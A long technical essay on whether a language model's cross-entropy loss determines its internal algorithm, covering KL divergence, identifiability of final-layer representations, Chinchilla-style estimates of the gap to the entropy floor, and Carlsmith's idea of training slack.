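# How far a language model's prediction accuracy determines its internal strategy

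## How language models are trained to predict text, and what an internal strategy is

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every unit of text that could come next. ChatGPT and Claude are both built on such programs. Developers train a language model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, the weights, until its probabilities fit an enormous body of existing writing. They measure the fit with a single number, the loss. A low loss means that the predictions are good, but it does not directly show how the program makes them. People write the training objective, but nobody specifies the algorithms the model ends up using. This point is central to the comparison between language models and human minds in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Finding out how much the loss reveals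 about those algorithms takes both mathematics and experiments.

### Tokens, contexts and probabilities

A language model processes text in units called tokens, which are common words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. Before the model runs, a fixed procedure called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens based on how often chunks of characters occur. OLMo 2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Its tokens average 4.79 characters on ordinary web text (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*).

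The context is the sequence of tokens before the one being predicted, up to a maximum length (4,096 tokens in the pretraining of the smallest OLMo 2 model). After the context "The food was", a model might give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" (an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, 2020). The model always outputs a complete distribution, with a probability for every token in the vocabulary and a total of 1. To generate text, software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole document. A rule for next tokens therefore carries the same information as a distribution over documents, as Cao and Vempala set out formally in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token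 Prediction* (2025).

### Pretraining and the loss

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks arranged as a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a second step that processes each position separately.

Pretraining starts from random weights. The training program takes a batch of text, runs the model at every position in it, and looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability:

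L(q) = − average of log q(next token | context)

Here q is the model's distribution. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats per token. A probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over OLMo 2's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.5. The program uses the loss to compute a gradient, which shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Pretraining repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, for many thousands of steps, taking the next batch each time.

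Two runs of the same training recipe can differ because the starting weights and the order of the data both come from a random number generator, whose output is fixed by a number called the seed. Some projects use a separate seed for each, as in *PA1-OPD* (2026), whose runs have a model seed of 12536 and a data seed of 34521. To measure the effect of chance, researchers train the same model repeatedly and change only the seed. A Stanford group did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists five of these copies at each of two sizes, every copy with its own seed.

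A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any further training. Developers then usually post-train it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Where one phase ends is partly a matter of labelling. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "base" for models that have already gone through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of more selective text, and a shorter stage on long documents. The selective text deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so a released base model may have been trained on more than raw text from the web.

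### Entropy, KL divergence and the gap

Even a predictor that outputs the true probabilities has an average loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. This average loss is called the entropy. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next character of passages. Scheibner and colleagues remark that training now essentially optimises success at this game.

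Suppose that only three tokens ever follow "The food was". The second column gives their true probabilities, and the numbers beside them are the outputs of two imperfect models.

| Next token | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| expensive | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| bland | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average loss in nats | 1.040 | 1.060 | 1.060 |

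The figure 1.040 is the entropy, and no model can average less. Each of the two models pays 0.020 nats more. That excess is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are equal. In symbols, with p for the true distribution:

H(p) = − Σ p log p

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log (p/q)

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The last line also holds for real text if H and KL are averaged over all contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. Cao and Vempala state it for whole documents of n tokens, and dividing by n gives the per-token version. The first term, the entropy floor, depends only on the text, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the second term. The second term is the gap between the model's loss and the floor.

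A small gap limits how wrong a model can be on average. Cao and Vempala bound the error in the result of any yes-or-no check on a model's output, and for checks on a single token the bound is the square root of half the gap. For a gap of 0.020 nats, that is about 0.10, which Model A nearly reaches by giving "delicious" a probability 0.10 too high. But the bound applies to an average over contexts. A context that makes up a millionth of the text can add only a millionth of its own divergence to the gap, and a context outside the support (the set of contexts with non-zero probability in the training distribution) adds nothing.

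A model's measured loss gives only an upper bound on the floor, which is the entropy of the text. The floor also doesn't account for the computation needed to reach it. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The number determines its factors, so the continuation has no entropy. But for much larger numbers of the same kind, a predictor would have to solve a problem that computer scientists generally assume is intractable.

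### Function, algorithm and weights

An internal strategy is the method a model uses to compute its predictions. The distinction between the method and the predictions follows the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme for describing any system that processes information at three levels. The top level is the input-output function, which specifies the distribution the model returns for each context. The middle level is the algorithm, the sequence of operations and intermediate results that leads from the context to the distribution. The bottom level is the weights that carry out the algorithm.

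*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Marr's scheme with sorting. Bubble sort goes through a list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass needs no swaps. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and joins the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Both algorithms compute the same function: they return the same answer for every list of numbers, so the answers alone cannot show which one was used. But on a thousand items, bubble sort can need about half a million comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than ten thousand.

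A model's weights determine its algorithm, and the algorithm determines the function it computes. But different algorithms can compute the same function, and different weights can implement the same algorithm. For example, renumbering a network's internal units and moving their connections with them changes the weights but not the computation. Running time can help identify which algorithm a sorting program uses, but it doesn't help with a standard transformer, which performs the same number of operations on every context of a given length, whatever algorithm its weights encode.

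Networks trained to nearly the same loss can use different internal strategies. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort 16 random whole numbers. The list determines the answer, so the entropy floor for the output is zero and the entire loss is the gap above that floor. Training brought it close to zero. The team kept the order of the data fixed and varied the starting weights, then disabled the second layer's attention step in each trained model. Some models still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others, called "two-stage" models, fell to about zero. When both layers had equal starting scales, 26 of 100 models were two-stage.

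The single-stage models attend to several numbers slightly larger than the current one, and later steps appear to pick the right one. In the two-stage models, the first attention step seems to supply a rough upper limit, which narrows the range the second step searches. This account of the mechanism is partly conjecture, although interventions on the attention steps support it. It is clearer that only the two-stage models sort lists much longer than any in training.

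These networks are a looser example than bubble sort and merge sort, because the two types compute different functions that agree on nearly all the training data. The single-stage models fail even on lists of 16 numbers if the numbers are consecutive, such as 40 to 55 in scrambled order. Random draws almost never produce such a list, so the failure barely affects the loss.

Whether two methods count as different strategies depends on the level of detail at which they are described. Earlier researchers had reported rival mechanisms in networks that perform modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds one abstract algorithm behind circuits that differ in detail, and attributes much of the disagreement to comparing models at different levels. A claim that two models "work differently"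 needs to state the level of detail and preferably a consequence of the difference, such as what happens on longer lists.

### The argument in four steps

The case for saying that a low loss leaves the internal strategy open runs as follows.

1. The minimum of the loss fixes the predictions. KL divergence is zero only between equal distributions, so a model at the entropy floor must output the true probabilities in every context within the support. The question that tests this step is what perfect prediction would settle about a model, and what it would leave unsettled.

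2. Real models stop above the minimum. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) divides the remaining KL divergence into a part due to imperfect optimisation and a part that no setting of the weights in that architecture could remove. Here the question is one of measurement: how large is the gap, and what could a gap of that size hide?

3. Many functions and algorithms lie at the level that real models reach. Models A and B in the table are two functions with one loss. The freedom left to a model's internals because training does not force the loss all the way to the floor is the optimisation slack. Whether it matters in practice depends on whether models with equal loss turn out to differ inside, and on whether any test can tell which strategy a given model uses.

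4. So something other than the loss decides among them. One candidate is inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data as well. The seed and the make-up of the training data are others. This step leads to the question of why training favours some strategies, and how far a change of data or objective alters the outcome.

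The third step joins two claims that need different support. The first is that several algorithms can compute the same function, as bubble sort and merge sort do, which is true even with no gap. The second is that the gap leaves room for methods that disagree with one another, and with the truth, by small amounts or in rare contexts. The second matters more to anyone relying on a model, because these disagreements can show up in its behaviour. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make a closely related argument in *Position*, that language models at zero or near-zero KL divergence from each other can behave in markedly different ways, and that researchers should look to inductive biases for the explanation. This does not establish how often such differences occur in large models. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether the choice of strategy depends on the seed in larger models trained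 on natural data, as it does in their sorting networks.

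## What perfect prediction would settle

The first step of the argument is that a model at the entropy floor must output the true probabilities, and no loss value can support a stronger conclusion. Perfect prediction fully determines the model's predictions in contexts that have nonzero probability, but it determines the rest of the model only partly or not at all.

### Why only one set of predictions reaches the floor

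KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This result, called Gibbs' inequality, follows from the fact that the natural logarithm satisfies log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1.

Take one context, with true probabilities p and model probabilities q, and add up over the tokens that can follow it. (A model that gives zero probability to one of them has an infinite loss, so that case cannot arise at the minimum.) Putting t = q/p gives

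−KL(p‖q) = Σ p log (q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The last step holds because the model's probabilities for these tokens add up to at most 1, since the model may have put some probability on tokens that never follow. For the divergence to be zero, both "≤" signs must be equalities. The first is an equality only if q = p for every token that can follow. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the model must give every other token a probability of 0.

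The gap is the average of these divergences over contexts. Divergences are never negative, so the gap is zero only if the divergence is zero in every context that has positive probability. A model at the floor therefore matches the true distribution in all of those contexts.

Models that make different predictions can have the same loss if that loss is even slightly above the floor. Suppose that a context has two possible continuations, "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. The floor is 0.611 nats, and only a model that gives "yes" a probability of exactly 0.7 reaches it. A model that gives "yes" 0.60 and one that gives it about 0.79 both have a loss of 0.632 nats, which is 0.022 above the floor. Close to the floor, the excess loss grows with the square of the error in the probability, so a model that gives "yes" 0.69 is only about 0.0002 nats above it.

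With two contexts, the set of equally good models is already a curve. Suppose each context makes up half the text and the true probability of "yes" is 0.7 in both. A model with an average excess loss of 0.022 nats could then assign "yes" a probability of 0.60 in both contexts, 0.60 in one and 0.79 in the other, or exactly 0.70 in one and about 0.56 in the other. On a graph with one axis for each context, all such pairs form a closed loop around (0.70, 0.70). The loop shrinks to that point as the excess falls to zero, and each further context adds a dimension to it.

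### Contexts that never occur

The proof covers only the support, which is the set of contexts with nonzero probability. A model also returns a next-token distribution for contexts with zero probability, but there is no correct distribution for it to match. The true probability of the next token is the probability of the context and token together divided by the probability of the context, and here both are zero.

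Reizinger and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial language whose texts consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". The language has two rules. The numbers of a's and b's must match, and no a may come after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no text in the language begins with it. A model could still continue it with two b's, which would satisfy the first rule. Whether a model does this doesn't affect its loss, so models with perfect test loss can continue the prompt differently.

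The team trained a transformer on this language and gave it rule-breaking prompts of eight symbols. Averaged over 20 seeds, it kept the first rule in 43.7% of cases, while an untrained model never did. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on examples that encouraged the rule and one on examples that discouraged it. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss but kept the rule at very different rates. Because the two extra models were deliberately trained to differ, they show that such differences are possible, not that ordinary training often produces them.

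In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) compared five architectures on six languages of this kind, without such an extra term. In one language, every text starts with b and contains an even number of a's. Three of the architectures had almost the same test loss: 0.276 for the LSTM (an older design that processes text one token at a time), 0.274 for Mamba (a more recent alternative to the transformer) and 0.277 for the transformer. On prompts that start with a, which never occur in the language, the LSTM kept the number of a's even in 86% of cases, Mamba in 59% and the transformer in 45%, where chance is 50%.

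These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The three architectures also scored differently on ordinary prompts from the language (93%, 63% and 39%), so they had not all learned it. The transformer's results also varied widely between seeds. Mészáros and colleagues report each run's lowest loss and highest accuracy, which may come from different points in training. No one architecture is generally best at extending rules, since the transformer did best on the four more complex languages.

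It is unclear how much of this carries over to natural text, since almost any string could appear somewhere on the web, if only as a typing error. If every context has some positive probability, none is exempt as impossible, and reaching the loss floor fixes the model's prediction in all of them, as Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge. Very rare contexts still have almost no effect on the loss, however.

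### What the minimum means for a finite sample

Developers have only a sample of text, not the true distribution, and training lowers the average loss on that sample. Gibbs' inequality applies here too, with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities, so the training loss is the entropy of the sample plus the KL divergence from the sample's frequencies to the model. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the sample's frequencies. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis) gives the example of the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer" and "reviewer" follow with different frequencies. A model that minimises the training loss reproduces those frequencies exactly and gives zero probability to every word that did not follow the context in the sample.

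If a context occurs only once in the training text, an exact minimiser of the training loss gives its observed continuation a probability of 1. Most contexts of several hundred tokens occur only once, so the minimiser would be close to a recording of its training text. Its loss on new text would become infinite at the first continuation to which it had given a probability of 0. Pretraining that goes through its text about once does not come near this minimum. Each batch is new to the model, so the loss on it estimates the expected loss on fresh text.

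Finite weights cannot reach the minimum of the training loss. The softmax function turns a language model's token scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so no probability is ever exactly zero. Thrampoulidis shows how the loss can still approach its minimum. Some weights settle at values that reproduce the observed frequencies, while others grow without limit in a direction that pushes the probabilities of unobserved tokens towards zero.

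There can be infinitely many such solutions. Thrampoulidis proves this for a linear model, in which every context has a fixed list of numbers and training adjusts only the weights that turn the list into scores. The result holds whenever each list has more numbers than there are distinct training contexts and no list is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the only two training contexts have the lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each token has three weights, and its score is the sum of each number in the list times the corresponding weight. The third weight never affects a prediction on the training text because both lists have a zero in that position. But a new context with the list (0, 0, 1) gets its scores from the third weights alone, so two models that agree on the whole training set can differ arbitrarily in their predictions for it.

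The counting argument does not apply directly to large language models, because their lists have thousands of entries, their training sets contain many billions of contexts, and training also adjusts the lists. Still, a perfect fit to a sample fixes a model's predictions only for the contexts in that sample, and its predictions for other contexts depend on how it generalises.

### The algorithm stays open

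If every context had a positive probability and the loss were the true expected loss, reaching the lowest possible loss would determine the model's predictions in every context. Different algorithms could still compute those predictions, just as bubble sort and merge sort can produce the same sorted list.

Different methods can compute the same function, even one small enough to write out in full. Exclusive or (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One method checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and returns 1 if either holds. The two methods agree on all four possible pairs of inputs.

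In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR perfectly. They then searched exhaustively for ways to describe how it worked using logic gates. Many parts of the network computed XOR on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations. The team also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal states, and the output always changed as each algorithm predicted.

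This result concerns rival descriptions of a single network, not two networks with different strategies. It makes the problem harder because the researchers had the network's complete weights and behaviour, and the usual standards of evidence still did not single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter standards that might, and whether an explanation needs to be unique to be useful.

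Limits on a model's size rule out some strategies that the loss permits, including pure memorisation. In principle a lookup table could predict perfectly, since a model with a maximum context length has a finite number of possible inputs. For the vocabulary and context length of the smallest OLMo 2 model, a table with a row for every context would need about 10^20,485 rows. Most of those contexts are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many for any computer to store. A perfect predictor of realistic size would therefore have to reuse intermediate results across contexts, but many different computations would still be possible.

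### What the predictions fix in the final layer

There is one place inside a model where perfect prediction has definite consequences: the last layer, just before the scores. Most language models, including GPT-2, compute their probabilities in the form

q(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Here f(x) is the final-layer representation, a list of M numbers that the network computes from the context x, and g(y) is a list of M numbers that the model has learned for the token y. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

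Doubling every number in f(x) and halving every number in g(y) changes no score, and neither does rotating both lists in the same way. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under one further condition, only linear changes like these leave the model's predictions the same.

The further condition, called diversity, is that the model uses all M of its dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to a reference token y₀ and a reference context x₀. There must be M tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and M contexts whose differences f(x) − f(x₀) are too. For the tokens, this requires a vocabulary larger than M. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and an M of roughly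 a thousand, so Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet.

The linear identifiability theorem applies to two models that have the same M and give equal predictions for every context and token, if one of them satisfies the diversity condition. For any such pair, there is an invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for every context x, where f belongs to the first model and f′ to the second.

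The proof takes three steps.

1. Divide the probability of a token y by that of the reference token and take the logarithm. The denominators cancel, which leaves f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)). Since the predictions are equal, this number is the same in both models.

2. Do this for M tokens whose differences are linearly independent, and make those differences the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the second model. The M equations combine into Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x), where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.

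3. Linear independence makes L invertible, so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x). The matrix in front of f′(x) is A. It contains only token differences, so it is the same for every context, and the condition on contexts guarantees that it is invertible.

A property of a model is identifiable if the model's predictions fix it. By this theorem, the final-layer representation is identifiable up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change distances, angles and the meaning of any single number in the representation, but it preserves whatever a linear probe can detect. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, which researchers fit to detect a property of the text, such as its language. If a probe works on one model, it works equally well on any model with the same predictions once its weights are suitably converted. But the proof applies to one context at a time, so if two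 models agree only on the support, the map relates their representations only there.

Roeder and colleagues first checked the theorem in a simulation that met all its conditions. They trained two networks from different random weights to sort points on a plane into 18 classes, and after about 4,000 training steps a linear map aligned the two networks' representations almost perfectly. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on roughly 2,000 sentences. After the best linear map, the models' final layers were much more alike than three earlier layers were. This comparison is only suggestive, because the four models differ in M and in their predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to any of the pairs.

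The theorem treats f as a single function from context to representation and does not cover the earlier layers, which compute that function. A network that used bubble sort and one that used merge sort could have identical final layers, each encoding the next number to output. Perfect prediction therefore determines the form of the final representation, but not the strategy that produced it.

### Which linear properties all perfect predictors share

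The diversity condition can fail, and two developers may choose different values of M. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) work out what equal predictions imply without assuming diversity or equal M. Suppose f(x) has three entries but the tokens' lists differ only in their first two. The third entry then adds the same amount to every token's score, and softmax cancels it. That entry could encode anything, however distorted, without affecting any prediction. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make equal predictions exactly when invertible linear maps relate the parts of their representations that affect the predictions. The predictions also determine how many dimensions those parts have.

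They use this result to ask which of the linear patterns found in language models must be common to all models with the same predictions. One such pattern involves a passage followed by a question about it, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the part of the combined text's representation that decides between "yes" and "no" is a fixed linear function of the passage's representation alone, so a linear probe on the passage can already recover the answer. If the directions involved all lie within the part of the representation that affects the scores, then either every model with those predictions has this pattern or none does.

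A second pattern is parallelism: the difference between the lists for "easy" and "easiest" points in the same direction as the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects the scores, this is equivalent to a statement about probabilities alone, namely that for some non-zero constant β and every context x,

log [q(easy | x) / q(easiest | x)] = β log [q(lucky | x) / q(luckiest | x)]

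All models with equal predictions share this property because it is a regularity in the predictions, expressed as geometry. Outside that part, models with identical predictions can differ in whether parallelism holds.

Yet researchers regularly see parallelism in plots of whole representations, where large distortions in the unused dimensions would hide it. Equal predictions cannot explain this. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that an inductive bias of the architecture or training method may keep the distortions small. They do not test either explanation.

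They also give two reasons why real models may be unable to reach the floor. A fixed M limits which distributions a model can express, and softmax cannot give an impossible text a probability of zero. The theorems apply only when predictions are exactly equal, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar final layers.

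## How large the gap to perfect prediction is, and what it can hide

Nobody can measure a language model's gap to perfect prediction directly, because nobody knows the entropy of real text. Researchers estimate that entropy by training models of many sizes, recording how the loss falls, and extrapolating to the value at which it would stop falling. These estimates put the gap for large models between a little over 0.1 and several tenths of a nat per token. Some shortcuts a model could take would add thousands of times less than that to its loss.

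### The Chinchilla estimate and its correction

The best-known extrapolation comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the final losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model with which the team tested its conclusions:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

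N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text. The term with N is the excess loss of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters. The term with D is the additional loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample.

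Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives 0.083 + 0.163, so its loss would be about 0.25 nats above the fitted floor.

That figure is probably too high. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, and that the published exponents were rounded too coarsely. With 1.4 trillion tokens, rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the last term by 15%.

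| Fit, for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Floor | Cost of finite size | Cost of finite training | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 |

The loss due to finite model size hardly changes between the fits. Nearly all the difference is in how much of the remaining loss is entropy and how much further training could remove. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for their entropy estimate, about a fifth of the gap.

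Even that error may be too small, because it is based on the assumption that the best fit is the right one to extrapolate. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other parameter values that matched four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, at least as well as the values found by the standard method. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of computing power used in the data. Depending on the dataset, equally good fits gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. This is partly because the standard method often misses the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

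The floor is an extrapolation to infinite model size and infinite data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well, but that its predictions get worse for models further from those used in the fit, which is another reason to treat the floor with caution.

A better-fitted curve would still only show where the loss levels off for models of that type. The formula treats all the remaining loss as unpredictability in the text. Some of that text could be predictable in principle but too hard for those models to predict, such as the factors of a very large number. The true minimum loss would then be lower, and the gap to perfect prediction larger.

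The floor also depends on how much context the predictor has. Scheibner and colleagues tested four models on web text and found that the loss kept falling out to about 10,000 characters of context, though on poetry it seemed to level off. They note that the result is compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, although the decline is much slower than earlier data suggested. We therefore can't learn much about a model that can use long contexts from a floor estimated with short ones.

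### Newer estimates

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, evaluated 77 public models on web text collected in August 2026, which they were unlikely to have trained on. The paper puts the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. A byte is roughly one character of English, and measuring per byte lets us compare models with different tokenisers.

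The largest model in Delphi, an openly released family, has 9.7 billion parameters and had a loss of 0.446 nats per byte on this text. Its tokens average about 4.9 bytes, so its loss is about 2.2 nats per token. That leaves a gap of about 0.6 nats per token, or 0.55 to 0.9 depending on which estimate of the floor is used. Delphi is smaller than Chinchilla and was trained on far less text, but this explains only part of the difference between their gaps, because the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a gap of 0.33 for a model with Delphi's size and amount of training text. The rest must come from the different text and tokeniser, and from the uncertainty about the floor.

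Larger models come closer to perfect prediction. In a separate comparison with short contexts, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the loss of Kimi-K2-Base, a base model from Moonshot AI, at 0.638 bits per byte and used a working floor of 0.593. The gap is about 0.03 nats per byte, or 0.15 nats per token at the same token length.

The floor cannot be higher than any measured loss, so comparing models on the same text puts a lower limit on the weaker model's gap without fitting a curve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, part of a disputed proposal to use loss as a safety measure, reports cross-entropy loss (log-perplexity) on one internal test set. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer OpenAI models below 0.8. GPT-4 was therefore at least about 0.11 above the floor for that text, and GPT-3.5 at least about 0.19. This method gives no lower limit for the newest model, because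 there is no better model to compare it with.

A gap of 0.16 nats means that the model gives the actual next token, on geometric average, about 85% of the probability a perfect predictor would. This is close, but because it is an average, the model can still make large errors in rare contexts.

### What an addition shortcut would cost

Suppose that one token in 10,000 of the training text is the answer to an addition problem. One model adds exactly. Another is identical except that it uses a heuristic, and its loss on those answers is 0.5 nats higher. The difference in average loss is

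0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 nats per token

The numbers are invented, and finding out how real models add takes experiments on their internals. Still, a penalty of half a nat multiplies the probability of the right answer by 0.61, which reduces 0.99 to 0.60, so a page of sums would be enough to show the difference between the two models.

In the average loss it all but disappears. An extra 0.00005 nats is about one three-thousandth of the gap in the refitted Chinchilla law, and one five-thousandth of the gap in the original. It is also far smaller than the differences that chance produces between runs of the same recipe:

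- Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a model of 300 million parameters with five different seeds and estimated a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 nats. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the order of the data gave 0.0072.
- *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports 0.0027 nats across five seeds for a model of 50 million parameters, trained on much more text.
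- *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compares models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on three different samples of a billion tokens. The standard deviation was between 0.0002 and 0.003, depending on the training settings.

Even the smallest of these figures is four times the loss the shortcut adds. With a standard deviation of 0.0027, an investigator comparing only final losses would need about 23,000 runs of each kind of model before the difference reached two standard errors. These models are small by current standards, and the variation may shrink with scale, but it would have to shrink a great deal before a practical number of runs could detect the shortcut this way.

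The seed affects the predictions as well as the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took models that differed only in their seed, averaged the logarithms of their probabilities, and measured how much combining the predictions this way reduced the loss. The reduction is larger when the models disagree more. For three copies of the largest Delphi model, they estimate the disagreement at about 0.016 nats per byte, or 0.08 nats per token, which is 9% to 14% of the gap, depending on the floor. The copies share the remaining errors, so comparing seeds would not reveal them.

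Much of what matters about a model can account for only a small share of its improvement in loss. The blog post *Dmitry's Koan* illustrates this with n-grams, which are statistics of short token sequences. Sequences of up to three or four tokens account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model from Meta, yet the Llama model is clearly not mainly a table of short phrases.

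### Carlsmith on slack

Whether training would leave the addition heuristic in place depends on how hard it pushes towards the best score. In *On "slack" in training*, Carlsmith calls the looseness of that pressure "slack". He writes about reward but uses the term for any feedback signal used in training, so his account also covers the loss in pretraining.

If a certain kind of model would score below what it is capable of, we have a strong reason to expect that training with little slack won't produce it, but only a weak reason if there is a lot of slack. Carlsmith compares low slack to a firm that fires anyone whose profits slip, and high slack to a firm where people can drink martinis at lunch as long as they occasionally bring in some money.

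He distinguishes slack from a different problem, which is training data too narrow to tell two goals apart. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, in environments where coins are the only gold objects. A model that pursues anything gold collects just as many coins as one that pursues coins, so stronger pressure towards the maximum reward cannot favour either. A new environment could separate them, such as one in which gold cupcakes are easier to reach than gold coins. Slack, by contrast, leaves room for models that collect fewer coins because they sometimes go after red things or spend too long thinking.

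The addition example can take either form. If the heuristic adds 0.5 nats of loss per answer, the training text already contains the evidence against it, and it can survive only if the training pressure against it is weak. Suppose instead that the text contains only sums of two numbers below 100. A memorised table of 10,000 answers would have exactly the same loss as real addition, but would fail on sums of three-digit numbers. Training for longer on the same text would not help, because those sums lie outside its support, where even a gap of zero does not determine what the model predicts.

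The gap to perfect prediction overstates the slack, perhaps by a factor of two, because Carlsmith measures slack against what a model could score given its capabilities. In the refitted Chinchilla law, 0.081 of the 0.157-nat gap comes from the model's finite size, and no amount of training pressure on a model of that size would remove it.

He guesses that pretraining has less slack than later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and that developers could reduce it by training for longer on more data. He is not confident in this, because he has no precise way to measure slack and thinks the concept may be misleading.

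### Whether the gap is a budget

The gap is the sum of the errors a model still makes, and training does not set it aside as an allowance. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) writes it as a sum in which each pattern in the text contributes its remaining error multiplied by its frequency. In that account, models learn common patterns first, and the gap comes mostly from rare patterns they have not yet learned. A bad method of addition would add to this total rather than use up spare room in it. This is a good reason not to read 0.157 divided by 0.00005 as room for some 3,000 shortcuts like the addition heuristic.

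Like the loss, the gradient is a sum over tokens, so the answers to addition problems contribute their own term whatever the model's loss on everything else. If a small change to the weights would improve the model's predictions of those answers without making its other predictions worse, gradient descent will tend to make that change, whether the gap to perfect prediction is 0.16 nats or 5 nats.

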